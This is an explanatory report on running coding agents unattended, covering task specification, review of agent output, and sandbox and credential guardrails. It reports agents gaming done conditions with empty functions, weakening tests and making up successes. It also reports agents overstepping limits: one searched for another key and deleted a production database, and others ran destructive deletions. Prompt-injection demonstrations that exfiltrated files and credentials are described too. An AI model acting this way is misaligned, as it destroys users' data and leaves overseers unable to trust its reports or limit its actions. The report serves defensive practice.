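| OpenAI's internal product, five months | A folder of designs and plans, with a 100-line `AGENTS.md` as a guide to it | Automatic checks of the code's structure, and agents that operated the app | Three engineers, later seven, set priorities and judged results; agents did most code review |
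| Bun, 11 days | The existing program and a 600-line translation guide | An existing suite with over a million checks | One engineer monitored the agents on most days |
| Desktop app, 42 hours | The existing app and about a day's work on design documents | The full set of tests at each of 18 checkpoints | Separate agents reviewed every change |

Work on the internal product started slowly, which Lopopolo attributes to an underspecified environment in which Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed. The team first tried one big `AGENTS.md`, but it crowded out the task and soon went out of date. They replaced it with a short guide to other documents, and turned important rules into automatic checks whose error messages explain how to fix the problem. The engineers still spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they automated the cleanup too. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the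 results will carry over to projects without a similar investment.

Sumner (2026) describes two more problems in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. When up to 64 agents began on the rest, some used commands that disturbed the others' unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Later, the agents' instruction was to get every part of the program to compile. They did this partly by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, which the done condition allowed. Sumner changed the instructions for the agents that reviewed the code, and the problem stopped within hours.

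Bun's rewrite from Zig to Rust with AI cost about $165,000 at public prices. It introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig version. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three conditions for repeating this: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and the willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work.

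All four are selected cases. Choi and Lopopolo work at OpenAI, Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, and the desktop developer was writing about a personal record. None of them reports how many equally well-prepared runs failed, so we can't tell how much the preparation improved the odds. For Bun and the desktop app, the old program also defined what the new one should do, but someone asking for a new product has no existing program to use as a reference.

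### The case for shorter descriptions

A detailed description isn't always worth the time it takes to write. Suppose a complete description takes 20 minutes longer than a brief request and a few answers, and raises the success rate from 49% to 75%, as in GPT-5.6 Luna's results. If a failed run wastes an hour of the user's time, the longer description saves 16 minutes on average, less than the extra 20 minutes it took to write. If a failure wastes an eight-hour day, it saves about two hours on average.

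Detail can also lock in a bad design. A ten-page specification of the payment retry module would have made the double charge more likely, because it would have given the agent less reason to question the design. This is a reason to specify results and limits more precisely than methods. Lopopolo's team, for example, required Codex to check the form of incoming data but let it choose the software library.

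Models are also getting better at working out what people mean, and OpenAI tells users that Codex often gets good results from imperfect prompts. But Liu and colleagues found a 53-point loss with GPT-5.6 Sol, and in *SWE-Clar* the best available model from the GPT-6 family failed a third of the jobs even after asking as many questions as it chose to. Even a better model can't infer facts that nobody has written down, such as which customers have a special discount. Agents can also respond differently to two wordings of the same request, so it remains useful to state precisely when the task is done, even if the rest of the description is short.

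A good compromise is to let the agent do some of the writing. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to interview the user about a rough idea, or using plan mode, and then reviewing the plan before work begins. In *SWE-Clar*, an agent's software met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the agent could explain it correctly after the interview, and 34% to 68% of the time when its explanation was wrong. Reading the agent's account of the task before it starts is therefore an easy way to find misunderstandings, though it can't reveal a requirement that neither the user nor the agent knows about.

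### One long task or several short ones?

Hall (2026), in *Long-running coding agents*, recommends dividing work wherever someone has to make a decision, for example between investigating a problem, designing a solution and building it. "Improve the billing service" has no clear end, so Hall suggests asking the agent to add a check against duplicate charges, show that it works, and stop before changing the database's structure. Each new task starts with a short note of verified facts, so the agent doesn't inherit earlier guesses. But Hall warns that for a small edit, the handover can take longer than the edit itself.

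Splitting a job does not by itself make success more likely. At OpenAI's October success rates, a six-hour task succeeds 35% of the time and a three-hour task 46%, so two three-hour parts would both succeed at the first attempt only 21% of the time.

The advantage comes from checking between the two short tasks. If a person can recognize each failure and restart that part, the short tasks take about 13 hours of work on average, compared with 17 for repeating the long one, but they need about 4.3 checks instead of 2.9. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic for a task the agent can't do. Short tasks are therefore better when checking is quick and a mistake in the first part would spoil the next. A long task is better when checking takes a person an hour, or when nobody will be available until morning.

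In the successful long runs, the agents worked through a series of short tasks with an automatic check after each. Choi asked for milestones small enough to finish and check in one pass, and the desktop app had to work at each of its 18 checkpoints. Without automatic checks, somebody has to inspect the intermediate results, and a single long run postpones that inspection until the end.

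## What does it take to check an agent's output?

Suppose the agent repairing `add_month` has met its done condition. The new test for January 31 passes, all the old tests pass, and the final report describes the fix accurately. The function now turns January 31 into February 28. But if the billing program calculates each invoice date from the previous one, the following invoice falls on March 28, and a customer who always paid at the end of the month will pay on the 28th from then on. This bug passes the tests because none of them covers two months in a row.

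Tests miss many real bugs. The blogger Pawel Huryn maintains a benchmark of 105 bugs in two working programs, most of which the developers had already fixed. Huryn undid the fixes, and both programs still pass all their tests.

An agent that is allowed to edit the test files can also delete a failing test or replace the expected answer with whatever its code returns. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* separately measures such reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it. The agent's own report isn't enough to show that it did the task either, since agents sometimes make up successes, as the Terminal-Bench runs showed.

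An agent's work can fail a test and still be correct. In a discussion of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. An agent may fail only because it chose a different function name.

### How many passing changes would a maintainer accept?

In a study published in March, METR (2026) had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Maintainers decide what goes into a project, and these four worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which are all in the benchmark. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions. The code came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

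METR mixed the agents' changes with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore scores 50%. Even after this correction, scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points lower than scores from automatic tests, and METR concludes that roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged. Without the correction, maintainers accepted about 40% of the agents' passing changes, judging by METR's figures.

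The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason:

- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.
- The change broke something else.
- The change did not properly solve the problem, although the tests had passed.

Code quality accounts for much of the difference between models. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but most of the extra passes failed review for poor quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models. When METR converted the results into time horizons, Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes if judged by tests and about 8 minutes if judged by maintainers. The exact lengths are uncertain, but such a gap could explain part of the difference between benchmarks and real work that Naam complains about.

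The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while the human authors had usually revised their changes after earlier reviews. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code, and expects better prompts to solve many of the problems. But it had the maintainers overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The models tested are now old.

Experienced maintainers accepted only 68% of the changes that their own projects had accepted, though they rated the average one as 90% of the way to being ready. Some of this comes from the setup, since the issues were old and the projects' usual automatic checks weren't running. But it suggests that a single reviewer's verdict is noisy, especially when the code works and the reviewer is judging whether it is good enough.

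### FrontierCode 2.0

For newer models, the closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers don't read each submission here. Instead, as Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain, more than 20 of them built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and wrote down what a change must satisfy before they would merge it. The grader then applies these criteria:

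| Question | How the grader answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | It adds its own tests and runs them. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to the agent's solution |
| Does everything else still work? | It runs the project's build and style checks |
| Are the agent's new tests any good? | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Did the agent change only what it needed to? | It limits which files and how many lines may change |
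| Is the code well written? | A language model reads the change with specific instructions from the maintainer |

Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

A blocker can be subtle. One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where `LOG_WARNING` writes, only the first line will go to the new place. This is a reason for a maintainer who will look after the program for years to refuse the change, though it doesn't matter to someone who needs a script for one afternoon.

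Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has 43% more blocking criteria, and its tasks require changes to more files. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent can infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one function and a related function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. In the billing program, the related function could be one that adds a year to February 29.

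The stricter FrontierCode 2.0 widened the gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5.5, with Kimi K3 trailing by 28 points, compared with 10 on version 1.1. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in Anthropic's own tests in November, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%.

Fable's score of 49.1% is the minimum share of its changes that maintainers could merge, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. If the mergeable changes earned 85% of the points on average, for example, their share would be about 58%. The other 42% would still need more work, and someone would have to identify them.

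### A review in five steps

The table shows the same procedure for the `add_month` repair and for the November expense review from the previous section. The early steps are usually quick, and if the output fails one of them, the reviewer may not need to do the rest.

| Step | Repair of `add_month` | Expense review |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the result with the done condition | Open the billing page with an invoice dated the 31st | Check that all 64 forms are there and the totals match |
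| Read what changed | Read the diff, starting with the test files | Read the formulas, the "query" reasons and the list of assumptions |
| Rerun the checks independently | Run the original tests on a fresh copy of the project | Add up the claim forms without using the agent's totals |
| Try unusual cases | Add a month twice in a row; try December and leap years | Look at refunds, foreign currencies and duplicate receipts |
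| Look for unrequested changes | Check for edits to settings, other files and added libraries | Check for renamed files, sent emails and approved claims |

The reviewer of a code change should start with the test files, because if the agent has weakened a test, a pass doesn't show that the code works. For an independent check, the reviewer needs the tests as they were before the run. The reviewer also needs a copy of the project that the agent hasn't touched, since a file or setting left over from the run may be the only reason the program works.

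The reviewer also needs to check the agent's new test, and can easily do so with the FrontierCode method of running it on the old code. The test should fail there. If it passes, it doesn't detect the bug. The reviewer can then try cases that no test covers. For example, calling `add_month` twice, starting from January 31, takes a few seconds and gives March 28, which shows that the invoice date drifts.

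A diff shows only changes to the project's files. If the agent deleted a database record or sent a message, the reviewer has to check the run's log or, better, the database or mailbox itself.

Before Cognition's task writers accept a set of criteria, they play a lazy programmer and try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution. A reviewer can do this in a minute by thinking of the easiest way to satisfy the done condition and looking for that first. In the expense review, the agent could mark every row "query" and give "needs checking" as the reason, which would meet every condition in the request but leave the user with all the work.

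### Tracing figures to their sources

A spreadsheet report rarely comes with tests, so a reviewer has to trace some of its figures to their sources. For an expense row, that means opening the receipt and comparing the name, date, amount and category. A few rows often contain most of the money, so it makes sense to check all the largest amounts and then a random sample of the others.

If a share *e* of the rows is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* rows contains at least one wrong row is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*:

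| Share of rows that are wrong | 30 rows checked | 60 rows checked | 150 rows checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 78% |
| 2% | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| 5% | 79% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

Thirty correct rows in a sample rule out a very bad spreadsheet, but the true error rate could still be above 9%. Sampling is a good way to decide whether to trust the sheet in general, but it can easily miss a single wrong payment.

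The formula also assumes that errors are scattered at random, but an agent's errors often share a cause. If the agent misread one hotel's currency, every row from that trip is wrong and the rest may be correct. The sample should therefore include at least one row from each employee, currency and type of document. When a row is wrong, the reviewer should find the cause and check every other row it could have affected.

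Checking spreadsheet rows against receipts can't reveal a missing expense, because a missing expense has no row. So the reviewer should also take a few receipts from the folder and look for them in the spreadsheet. The agent's written summary needs checking too. Its totals should match the spreadsheet, and a document or a person should confirm any explanation, such as "travel was high because of the Lisbon conference".

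### How much review do agents' changes get?

Open-source projects on GitHub decide on many agent-written changes quickly. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents. The projects merged 71.5% of them overall and 82.6% of those from Codex. Half of the decisions on Codex's pull requests came in under an hour, while decisions typically took 9 hours for Devin's and 13 hours for those from GitHub's Copilot agent.

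*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents tried to make programs faster. Of those that were merged, half were merged within 1.2 hours and a quarter within about 6 minutes. These times include any wait before someone looked at the pull request, so the review took even less time. Six minutes is not much time to read a change and measure whether it made the program faster.

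Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged pull requests and found no feedback or corrections from a reviewer in 79% of them, including 165 of the 167 from Codex. This doesn't prove that nobody checked the changes, since a developer may have read them in Codex before opening the pull request.

Projects seem to have become more careful about checking agents' work. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' changes they merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, roughly the same as for human changes. Projects that still skipped reviews did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. Skipping reviews of tests is understandable because a bad test can't crash the product, but later reviews rely on those tests, so a weak one can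 let errors through for years.

Merge rates are also a poor measure of the quality of rejected work. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected pull requests and attributed 36% of the rejections to a clear failure by the agent and 31% to other causes, such as duplicates and inactivity. The remaining 33% had no visible reason. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 37% of rejections came within a day and without any comment from a person. Earlier studies summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that reviewers often abandon agents' pull requests, and that large changes are less likely to be merged and cause more friction. Some usable work is probably discarded because nobody has time to read it.

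A few agents can create a review backlog. A developer who needs 40 minutes to review a change and has two hours a day for it can review three changes a day. If the agents produce ten, the backlog grows by seven changes a day, or 35 in a working week. Starting more agents would make it grow faster.

None of these studies measured how many faults reviewers missed. The closest figure is METR's 68%, which concerns acceptable changes that reviewers rejected.

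### When is it quicker to do the work yourself?

Let *D* be the time the user would need to do the job without an agent, *w* the time to write the request, *k* the time to check the result and *p* the chance that the result is good. If the user does the job by hand whenever the agent fails, delegation takes *w* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*D* of the user's time on average. This is less than *D* only if

*w* + *k* < *pD*.

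If an agent succeeds half the time and a request takes five minutes to write, delegating a one-hour job saves time only if checking the output takes less than 25 minutes. For a 15-minute job, the check has to take less than two and a half minutes. Small jobs that need careful checking are therefore often quicker to do by hand, particularly for someone who already has the file open.

Some work takes as long to check as to do. To verify an agent's explanation of why customers are leaving, an analyst may have to go through the same data and interviews again. Then *k* is about as large as *D*, and delegation saves no time even if the agent is always right. It could still be worthwhile if the draft contains ideas the analyst would have missed.

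The maintainers in METR's study recorded how long each review took and estimated how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. This calculation requires both figures, but METR's account doesn't give them.

The formula also holds only if the check catches every failure. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, the request takes 5 minutes, the check takes 10 and the agent succeeds 80% of the time. With a perfect check, delegation takes an average of 27 minutes of the user's time. If the reviewer instead misses a quarter of the bad results, and each of these causes ten hours of extra work later, the average rises to 54 minutes, only 6 less than doing the job by hand. People make mistakes in their own work too, so a fair comparison would count those. A longer check can easily save time overall here. If another 10 minutes of checking caught all the bad results, the average would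 fall to 37 minutes.

### Review by a second model

Having another model do the first review can reduce the work of checking. In Codex, a developer can write "@codex review" on a pull request or set reviews to run automatically. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* also describes a separate security review and custom rules that a team can put in `AGENTS.md`.

Automatic review can find faults that people have missed. While Cognition was preparing FrontierCode 2.0, an agent auditing the tasks found a security vulnerability in code that a project had already merged. People at Cognition reviewed the finding and reported it to the maintainers. Specific instructions seem to help reviewing agents, as they did in the Bun rewrite.

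But a model that writes good code isn't necessarily good at finding bugs. Salesforce's *VIBEPASS* reports that leading models struggle to find and fix subtle bugs, even though models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score above 90% on standard code-writing tests. Those models are no longer the newest, but Huryn's October results suggest that the problem remains. They cover 43 models and 105 bugs, and list 29 "survivors", presumably bugs that no model fixed.

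Adding more reviewers helps less if they all miss the same bugs. Suppose that each model misses 40% of bugs. If their misses were independent, three reviewers would together miss only 6.4%. But if 28% of the bugs are beyond every model, three reviewers would together miss at least 28%, and a fourth would hardly help. Bugs could escape every model because the models learned from similar code or because the bugs are hard. A reviewer from another company would be likely to help only in the first case.

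Automatic reviewers also raise false alarms, and each one takes a person time to check. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, gives the example of a function that doesn't check whether its input is within the allowed range. A reviewing model may report this as a bug, but the missing check is harmless if every part of the program that uses the function already guarantees a valid input. A reviewer that sees only the diff can't tell whether that is the case. Requiring a failing test with each reported bug therefore helps, as long as the test goes through the program the way a user would. The developer can then run the test instead of working through the reviewer's argument.

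The reviewing model should also get the original request and the done condition, since the monitor in the Terminal-Bench study recognized more lost runs when it had the task's requirements. This won't help if the request itself is mistaken. A reviewer comparing the payment retry module with the shop owner's request would find that they match. To catch the double charge, the reviewer needs access to the payment records and a reason to look at them.

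## Which guardrails limit the damage an unattended agent can do?

Some guardrails have to work during the run. A reviewer can reject a bad code change before it does any harm, but a review the next morning comes too late if an agent has already deleted customer records or emailed the customers.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and clearer requests make failures less likely, while restricted access and backups limit the damage.

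A company that runs many agents needs to limit the damage from accidents as well as make them rarer. Suppose one run in 1,000 does something seriously destructive and the company starts 5,000 runs a year. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is 99%, and it is still 39% with a model that causes them a tenth as often. Either figure is far too high if the accident destroys the only copy of the customer database, but both may be acceptable if the damage takes someone an afternoon to fix.

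Each kind of guardrail limits a different kind of damage:

| Guardrail | What it limits | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| File and network limits | Damage outside the project, and data sent to unknown sites | Bad changes inside the project |
| Separate account with narrow credentials | What the agent can do in databases, mailboxes and other services | Mistakes within the access it has |
| Approval before certain actions | Risky actions that a person recognizes | Risky actions that a person approves anyway |
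| Backups and version history | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, payments and sent messages |
| Spending cap | The bill | Damage that is cheap to cause |
| Log | The time it takes to find the damage | The damage itself |

### File and network limits

A written instruction such as "don't touch anything outside this folder" depends on the model following it. With a sandbox, the operating system enforces the limit, so if the agent tries to delete a file outside the permitted folder, the command fails.

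*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI enforces file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows, with settings that the user controls. Bolin writes that OpenAI relies first on training the model to behave well, but the harness has protections too because Codex constantly runs commands on people's own computers, which is risky. According to OpenAI, the limits also apply to every program that a command starts, so an agent can't get around them by writing and running a script that deletes protected files.

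Anthropic chose different defaults for Claude Code. The table compares OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* with Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, as of December 2026 for Claude Code:

| | Codex on the user's computer | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Where commands can write | The project folder and temporary folders | The same, once the sandbox is on |
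| What commands can read | Almost everything | Most of the machine, including files with login keys |
| Internet access for commands | None | Only sites the user has allowed, a list that starts empty |
| Windows | Has its own sandbox | No sandbox, except inside a Linux subsystem |

Without its sandbox, Claude Code depends mainly on asking the user before it runs a command. That is reasonable when a developer is watching, but the Codex default is safer for an overnight run, especially for people who never open the settings. Both products let commands read a wide range of files, so the network limit is the main protection against secrets leaving the machine.

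Restricting where an agent can write limits what it can delete. In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up an old code repository, and according to Docker, the agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. `rm -rf` deletes folders without asking for confirmation, and `~/` is the user's home folder, which usually holds all of a person's documents. This is one user's account, retold by a company that sells software for isolating programs. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the repository would have permitted the first three deletions and blocked the fourth.

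Codex users have also reported accidental deletions. *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an anonymous summary, attributes them to cleanup commands that used `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the home folder's location. The agent deleted real files instead of temporary ones. The default sandbox should block this too, so the affected users had probably loosened its restrictions or approved the command.

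### Separate accounts and narrow credentials

Restricting which files an agent can reach on one computer can't protect a database on another company's servers. If the agent has internet access and a working access key, the key's permissions determine what the agent can do to that database.

*The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (2026), a secondhand account, describes how an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. This was the live database that its customers used. When the agent's credential did not work, it searched the project's code for another instead of stopping, and found an access key for Railway, the company that hosted the database. It assumed that the key worked only on the test copy and sent a delete request. The key had no such restriction, and the request destroyed both the production database and its backups. Railway's system carried out the request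 at once, without requiring a typed confirmation or a waiting period.

Either a key restricted to the test copy or backups that the agent's key could not delete would have made the incident a minor problem. The agent later admitted in detail that it had violated its instructions, which is a good reason not to count instructions as a guardrail.

Keeping the user's credentials away from the agent is safer still. According to OpenAI, Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files) where the agent's code runs. The machine gets a weaker credential for the session, which the user can cancel without changing any passwords.

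The same principle applies to office agents. An agent that prepares replies to customers needs to read the mailbox and write drafts, but it doesn't need permission to send. OpenAI lists agent identity among the protections for its own long-running agents. If an agent has its own account, the records also distinguish its changes from the user's.

Some jobs, such as restarting a server, seem to require wide access but don't. In early November 2026, lasertiger reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that Codex with GPT-6 Sol had badly damaged a Linux server it was supposed to restart. (systemd starts and manages most other programs on such a server.) The user put the cost at more than $10,000. This is one party's account, and the user's own instructions or settings may have contributed.

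Restarting a server requires administrator rights, but full rights also allow an agent to wreck the server. On Linux, the owner can instead give the agent's account permission to run the restart command and no other administrative command. That restriction would have prevented most of the damage described, and a full copy of the server taken just before the run would have made the rest repairable.

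### Backups that work

For code, the easiest backup is version history. Codex makes the folder where git stores a project's history read-only by default, so a mistaken command can ruin the current files but not the saved versions. In a folder without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode. Git can restore only what somebody has committed, so a developer with a day's uncommitted changes should commit them before starting a run.

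Databases and shared drives need their own backups, and these can fail when someone needs them. Tokar (2026), in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis*, retells a 2017 accident at the code-hosting company GitLab that involved no AI. An engineer trying to repair a secondary copy of the database cleared the live database's folder by mistake and noticed a second or two later. Several of GitLab's backup systems then turned out to be unusable, but a copy made six hours earlier for the test environment saved most of the data.

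The GitLab engineer caused the loss with a single command, and an agent can issue such commands all night. Before an unattended run, it makes sense to take a fresh backup, store it where the agent's credentials can't reach it, and restore it once as a test. With one backup a day, an accident at a random moment destroys 12 hours of work on average, while a backup taken just before the run limits the loss to changes made after that backup.

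### Caps and logs

A spending cap works like the step and time budgets described earlier, but it has to cover every account the agent can charge. Suppose a user has a subscription with a fixed weekly allowance, and the project folder contains an access key billed by the token. An agent that exhausts the allowance could keep running by using the key. To prevent this, the user would have to cap spending on the key too or remove it from the folder.

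Logs alone don't prevent damage, but after an accident they show which records to restore and which customers to call. They need to be stored where the agent can't edit them. Isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve the event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

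### Why approval prompts fail on long runs

Requiring a person to approve any action outside the limits can stall an unattended run. If each step has a 1% chance of needing approval, only 13% of 200-step runs will finish without stopping, and a run that stops at 11 p.m. waits until someone is awake to review the request.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users frustrated by the limits switch Codex to full access, in which the sandbox blocks nothing. Others write exceptions that are far too broad. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with `python`. Since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, this exception removes most of the protection even though the sandbox stays on.

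Permission prompts also become less useful as they become more frequent because, according to Anthropic, people pay less attention to each one. Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, though this doesn't prove they were inattentive, since most requests may well have been harmless. Still, someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands is less likely to notice that the next one ends in `~/`, the home directory.

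One remedy is to have the agent ask less often by giving it a sandbox, a safe area in which it needs no permission. Anthropic's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Another is to have software approve or deny the requests. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex sessions then stopped for a person about 200 times less often. Such software makes a harmful action less likely but doesn't limit the damage from one it approves. Claude Code's version lets through about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic recommends using it with a sandbox, not in place of one.

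Codex also has a setting for unattended runs, which turns approval prompts off and keeps the sandbox on. The agent works within the sandbox's limits, and any action outside them fails. This setting is easy to confuse with full access, which also runs without prompts but removes the limits. A company can restrict which modes its staff may use. The configuration that OpenAI published for its own use of Codex permits only the read-only mode and the mode that restricts writing to the workspace. It also allows expected websites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

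### Mistakes that the limits allow

A sandbox restricts where an agent can act, but it doesn't check whether an action is right. It would allow the faulty version of `add_month`, which slowly moves customers' invoice dates, because the agent has permission to edit that file. Similarly, an agent with permission to pay expense claims can pay the wrong ones while staying well within its limits.

A limit on which sites an agent can contact may also allow more than it appears to. Anthropic let Claude Cowork contact the company's own servers because the product can't work otherwise. In an outside researcher's demonstration of an attack, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because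 the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now also checks whose key each request carries. It is safest to assume that an agent allowed to reach a website can use every function the site offers, including uploads.

In another test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude completed it in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model had little reason to refuse it. Ordinary limits would have prevented the leak, either by blocking access to the credentials file or by blocking the unknown address.

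A sandbox may not cover all of an agent's tools. Claude Code's sandbox covers the commands that the agent runs, but its file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and locally installed connectors to other services run with the user's full access. This matters especially for office agents, which do much of their work through such connectors and could still email the wrong customer even if their file access is restricted.

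### Do strict limits defeat the purpose?

An agent that can't reach the internet, the database or the mailbox is very safe, but it can't do much of the work people want to delegate. In the Thoughtworks run, Codex couldn't repair its test environment because it had no internet access. Anthropic's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. The company would have refused this a year earlier, and it says the wider access has made its developers more productive.

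Part of the answer is to use narrower exceptions. Codex didn't need the whole internet there, only the sites that supplied the missing packages. But exceptions alone don't settle how much freedom an agent should have. A better guide is whether someone can undo the action:

| Action | How to undo it | Sensible rule for an unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code in a project with saved versions | Restore the last version | Allow |
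| Install software in a temporary container | Discard the container | Allow from approved sites |
| Change a spreadsheet that colleagues use | Restore it, but people may already have used the wrong figures | Work on a copy |
| Delete database records | Restore a backup, if it works | Block, or allow only on a test copy |
| Email a customer | Impossible | Save as a draft |
| Pay an expense claim | Ask for the money back | Prepare the payment for a person to approve |
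| Upload confidential files | Impossible | Block |

The same approval rule shouldn't apply to every action, because some mistakes cost much more than others. Suppose that asking a person costs $1 of their time, that 2% of the agent's actions are mistaken and that the person would catch every mistake. If a mistaken edit costs $5 to undo, asking prevents an average loss of only 10 cents, which doesn't justify the $1. Asking is worthwhile for payments if a mistaken one loses $400 for good, because it prevents an average loss of $8. At night, waiting for an answer can also delay the work by hours, but the agent can avoid most of the delay by doing the reversible work first and listing the payments for approval in the morning.

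Product makers already use parts of this approach. OpenAI intends its automatic approval to block harm that is serious or hard to reverse. Claude Cowork can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting. That mode is useful but incomplete, because an agent can still overwrite a report with an empty page, which is almost as destructive as deleting it.

The main weakness of approval rules is that someone has to classify each action correctly. The agent at PocketOS wrongly classified its deletion as affecting only a test copy, so a rule that relied on the agent's judgment would have failed there. Codex always asks before using a connected tool that the tool's maker has labeled destructive. This takes the decision away from the agent, but the label has to be right. Limits on the account or in the database are more dependable because they apply even when both the agent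 and the label are wrong.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on how people set up the system. If Railway had kept deleted databases for a week, PocketOS could have recovered from the same request. A company can therefore often give its agents more freedom by improving its backups or adding a waiting period to deletions. But a waiting period helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Correcting a wrong invoice date takes a minute on the day the agent changes it, but much longer after 400 customers have received their bills.

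## How well do agents serve people who are not experts?

Most ways of checking an agent's work need someone who can recognize a wrong answer. A non-expert is anyone who can't do that for a given task without help, such as a manager who asks for a booking app or a programmer who asks for a tax analysis. An accountant who has never written code may still be an expert when the task is a script that reconciles two ledgers, because the accountant knows what the script has to get right.

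### What the Codex usage study measured

Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. According to OpenAI, the number of non-developers with individual accounts had grown 137-fold since August 2025, and the number in organizations 189-fold, though both groups must have started very small. By June, knowledge workers made up about 20% of more than 5 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

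Codex use varied greatly by occupation. In organizations outside OpenAI, Codex produced 26.8% of the text that the average engineer got from Codex and ChatGPT combined. The share was 15.2% for data and analytics staff and 1.9% for legal staff. These averages are low mainly because most people had not used Codex at all.

People who did use the agent gave it longer tasks over time. The share of individual users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. More than 10% of all users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, but about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one at a time in the week studied.

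A model estimated the length of each job from the text of the request, so none of these figures measure success. An eight-hour request counts the same whether the agent finished it or produced nothing usable.

Johnston and colleagues classified people by what they mostly asked Codex to do, so their figures don't count non-experts. A restaurant owner who uses Codex to build a booking app probably counts as a developer. A lawyer who uses it to draft contracts counts as a non-developer, despite being able to judge the result well.

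### Success in real coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring success. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise in the task and judged whether the session had succeeded. The expertise rating used signs such as how precise the instructions were and who corrected whom. A "verified" success also needed hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

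| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

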